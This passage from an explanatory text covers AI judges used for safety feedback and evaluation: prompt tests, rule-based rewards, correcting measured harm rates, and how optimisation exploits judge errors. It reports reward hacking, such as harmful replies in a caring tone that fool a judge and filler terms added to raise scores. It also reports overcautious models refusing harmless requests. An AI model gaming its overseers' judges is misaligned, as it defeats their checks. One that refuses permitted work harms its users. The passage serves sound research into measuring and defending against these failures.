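When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers had probabilities near 0 or 1. Limiting the targets to between 0.40 and 0.60 worked better. In a standard preference model, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds, so a target of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02), or 3.9, and a target of 0.60 to a gap of 0.4. The limit therefore reduces the influence of confident answers to about a tenth, whether they are wrong or right.

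The labels (A) and (B) are neutral, and a principle takes the place of the supplied definition. The program picked one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) objects that guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the definition of harm to the model. If so, the feedback mostly reflects the concept of harm the model already had. Such feedback may suit a general assistant, but it would never produce a rule against mentioning alcohol.

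### Tests of a feedback judge's prompt

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the prompt of such a judge matters. Google's PaLM 2 Large chose the better of two replies or summaries, and the researchers compared its choices with people's on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. The table gives the agreement in per cent.

| Prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
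| Short instruction | 69.4 | 67.8 | 76.1 |
| with one example | 71.7 | 67.1 | 76.0 |
| with two examples | 72.1 | 66.8 | 75.7 |
| with step-by-step reasoning | 70.6 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| Detailed instruction | 70.1 | 67.6 | 77.4 |
| with two examples | 71.6 | 67.3 | 76.3 |

Examples helped only on harmlessness, where adding two to the short instruction raised agreement by 2.7 points. The samples are large enough that this gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is about as small as the gains harm judges got from examples in the tests described earlier. It also doesn't show whether the judge learned from the labels or from the format. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instruction lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent.

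The order of the candidates mattered too. When the researchers swapped two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position again in 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56 per cent. So they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a judge gives whichever candidate comes first a probability of 0.7, each candidate averages 0.5, and the preference model learns no preference from the pair rather than one based on order.

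People rated 88 per cent of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76 per cent for a model trained on human feedback and 64 per cent for the starting model. Yet the preference model used to train the AI-feedback model agreed with people slightly less often than the one used to train the human-feedback model (69.7 against 72.1 per cent). On summaries, too, a preference model with 74.2 per cent accuracy led to a better final model than one with 77.9 per cent. A judge's agreement with human labels therefore does not reliably predict the effect of training on it, and Lee and colleagues conclude that people have to evaluate the trained model itself.

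### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues replaced broad principles with narrow yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grader model with a few-shot prompt gives each statement a probability of being true, φ. The reward in training is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The researchers fit the weights w so that the ideal reply to a request scores above worse ones. In their experience, judging one narrow statement at a time was also more accurate than rating a reply against a long policy.

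Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's prompts. On this set, the smallest of four graders was right 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent. Because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same set, accuracy on new replies could be lower. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports such a drop on a software task, where a judge matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

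Models trained with larger graders were about as safe as those trained with smaller ones, but they refused fewer harmless requests. The smaller graders' errors had apparently taught the models to refuse too much. Human evaluators found that the model trained with the largest grader gave unsafe replies 2.7 per cent of the time and refused 3.0 per cent of harmless requests. They found no unsafe replies from a model trained on human safety labels, but it refused 15.3 per cent of harmless requests.

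These experiments date from 2024, and OpenAI's current graders may work differently, but the general approach has spread. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback was first used to choose between two replies, then for evaluation, and then for rubric rewards, where a judge scores a reply against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI and notes that little research has examined how well they resist gaming.

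### What a measured harmful rate contains

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones will flag 90 of the first kind and 45 of the second. It reports a harmful rate of 13.5 per cent, although the true rate is 10. In general,

m = ps + (1 − p)f

where m is the measured rate, p the true rate, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f its false positive rate. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.15, the same 1,000 replies produce 80 correct flags and 135 false ones, and the measured rate is 21.5 per cent.

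Rearranging the formula gives m = f + p(s − f), so a model that never produces harm still has a measured rate of f, here 5 or 15 per cent. Every real improvement also looks smaller than it is, because a one-point change in p changes m by only s − f points, which is 0.85 for the first judge and 0.65 for the second.

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the first judge, this is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 10 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the formula to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and add a margin of error. Leaving out small adjustments, the standard error is

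√[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/h₀ + p²s(1 − s)/h₁] ÷ (s − f)

where n is the number of judged replies, and h₀ and h₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people labelled to estimate f and s. With 1,000 judged replies and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the corrected rate in the example is 10 per cent, plus or minus about 5.2 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from f, because harmless replies are so much more common. Labelling 170 harmless and 30 harmful replies instead would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points for the same work.

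### When the correction makes things worse

The correction assumes that s and f are the same for every model compared. Suppose models A and B both produce 10 per cent harmful replies, but the judge has s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 on A's replies and s = 0.80 and f = 0.15 on B's, perhaps because of B's style. The measured rates are 13.5 and 21.5 per cent. If a researcher estimates the error rates on A and applies them to both models, A's corrected rate is 10 per cent, but B's is (0.215 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 19.4 per cent. The correction therefore widens the false difference from 8.0 to 9.4 points. If only 5 per cent of B's replies were harmful, its corrected rate would still be 15.6 per cent, and B would look less safe than A despite being safer.

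OpenAI's results suggest that this happens with real safety judges. Mu and colleagues had three automated judges assess replies to 790 unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of replies each judge called unsafe.

| How the model was trained | OpenAI's rule grader | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For helpfulness only | 30.7 | 26.3 | 14.3 |
| With rule-based rewards | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
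| With human safety labels | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If each judge had constant error rates and all of them used the same definition of harm, any two judges' results across the models would lie on a straight line. The line through the two safety-trained models predicts that Llama Guard 2 would flag about 30 per cent of the first model's replies, but it flagged less than half that. Either the error rates depend on the model, or the judges' definitions differ most on the kinds of harm that the first model produces.

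Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the effect on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The difference s − f, where s is now the share of correct answers that the judge accepted, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

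Errors can also depend on a feature of the text within one dataset. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Haiku flagged as toxic 12 per cent of non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51 per cent of those that used it four or more times. Deeper replies address someone more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 points per level of reply in Haiku's verdicts but fell slightly in the crowd's labels. The standard correction increased the false trend to 2.02 points. The bias did not appear in chatbot dialogues, so it may not affect the scoring of assistants.

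### Why training is harder on a judge

Training a model on a judge's scores, or picking the best-scoring of several replies, selects for whatever raises the score, including the judge's errors. Measuring a model does not, because the developer scores its replies without selecting among them. In this invented example, a model gives three kinds of replies to risky requests.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Judge's safety score |
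| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 90% | 0.90 |
| Harmful and plainly worded | 9% | 0.10 |
| Harmful, with a caring and responsible tone | 1% | 0.95 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this judge is 99 per cent accurate. Now suppose a program draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen reply is harmful if at least one of the n is of the third kind, or if all n are of the second:

chance of harm = 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

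| Replies drawn | Chosen reply is harmful (%) | Average score of the chosen reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 47.4 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 92.4 | 0.95 |

Sampling a few replies is enough to filter out plainly worded harm. Sampling more mainly finds the rare reply that the judge misreads, so the score keeps rising while the outcome gets worse. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model so that such replies become common.

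Only errors that differ between replies have this effect. If a judge added 0.05 to every score, the same reply would win. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the average bias. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar result for problems with checkable answers. With many draws, the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores, and average accuracy is a poor guide to this.

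Bai and colleagues saw a mild form of this in Constitutional AI. Models they trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to risky requests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a program that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's scores began surrounding every explanation with filler made up of terms the judge scored highly.

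*A Coin Flip for Safety* used safety judges and human labels to study what happens when a tester searches many replies for harmful ones. Picking the highest-scoring replies collected false positives. In one comparison, the search method with the most successes by the judge's count came last after the researchers allowed for wrong flags. False positives are expected when a judge scores many replies. If f = 0.05 and errors are independent, a judge would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 99.4 per cent of the time.

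### What an error costs in each use

| Use of the judge | Most costly error | Influence to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking models | Error rates that differ between models | Style of the judged replies |
| Filtering training data | Missing the same kind of harm every time | Prior concept of harm, where the policy departs from it |
| Giving rewards | High scores for something the model can learn to produce | Style and other surface features of the reply |
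| Blocking content | False alarms, when harm is rare | Supplied definition, and wording that shifts the cut-off |

For rankings, a prompt that makes the judge stricter with every model does limited damage: even the 24.2-point shift from wording in the HarmBench test left most of the ranking intact. Accuracy that changes from model to model, as safety judges' accuracy did on unfamiliar text, is more dangerous. The safeguard with the best evidence is to have people label some replies from each model. Fiedler had the most success with a method called PPI++, which starts from those labels:

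estimate = rate in the human labels + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the labelled replies)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. On the biology questions, the estimate put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. Gemma was in fact ahead, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true lead of 4.8 points.

A filter can look effective while consistently missing one kind of harmful reply. If 10 per cent of a million replies are harmful, filtering with a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 leaves 865,000 replies, of which 10,000, or 1.2 per cent, are harmful. But if those 10,000 are mostly stories, or mostly break one unusual rule, the model still trains on thousands of examples of that kind of harm. Even a small imbalance in the data can greatly change how the model behaves. In OpenAI's first attempt with human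 safety data, only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal. Safety data made up just 1 per cent of the preference data, yet the trained model refused every harmless request in the test. Adding examples of bad refusals fixed this.

Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that once an automatic score alone decides which product changes pass, nobody sees the outcomes that would reveal its errors, so a random share of those changes has to go to an independent check. The same applies to filters, so people have to read random samples of both the kept and the removed texts.

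When a judge's scores are used as the training reward, developers can use a second judge to check whether the model is exploiting the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A growing gap between their scores is a warning sign, since a fixed bias in either judge would keep the gap constant. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same kind of comparison. With small judges that did not reason before scoring, the training judge's score rose while the stronger judge's score collapsed. Judges that reasoned first were harder to exploit, but the models trained with them still got worse as training went on.

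A second judge cannot reveal an error that it shares with the first. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that safety judges used as rewards share a blind spot, and it argues for audits that do not rely on judges. Its own check included 200 replies labelled by two people. An audit of that size is affordable, but even if it found no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

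When a judge blocks content, the same error rates can make most of its flags wrong, because most posts are harmless. If 100 of a forum's 10,000 daily posts break the rules, a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 flags 90 of them and 495 innocent ones, so only 15 per cent of its flags are right. Sending flagged posts to a moderator avoids most wrongful removals and leaves 585 posts a day to read instead of 10,000, but it doesn't catch the ten rule-breaking posts that the judge missed. A judge trained to read policies may make fewer errors of both kinds on an unusual rule, if it passes the changed-definition test.

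When a judge is used to block posts, members can also select for its errors, because someone whose post comes down can reword it and try again. If each new wording had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, at least one of five attempts would pass 41 per cent of the time. The operator should measure how often at least one of several rewrites gets past the judge, as well as how often the original does.
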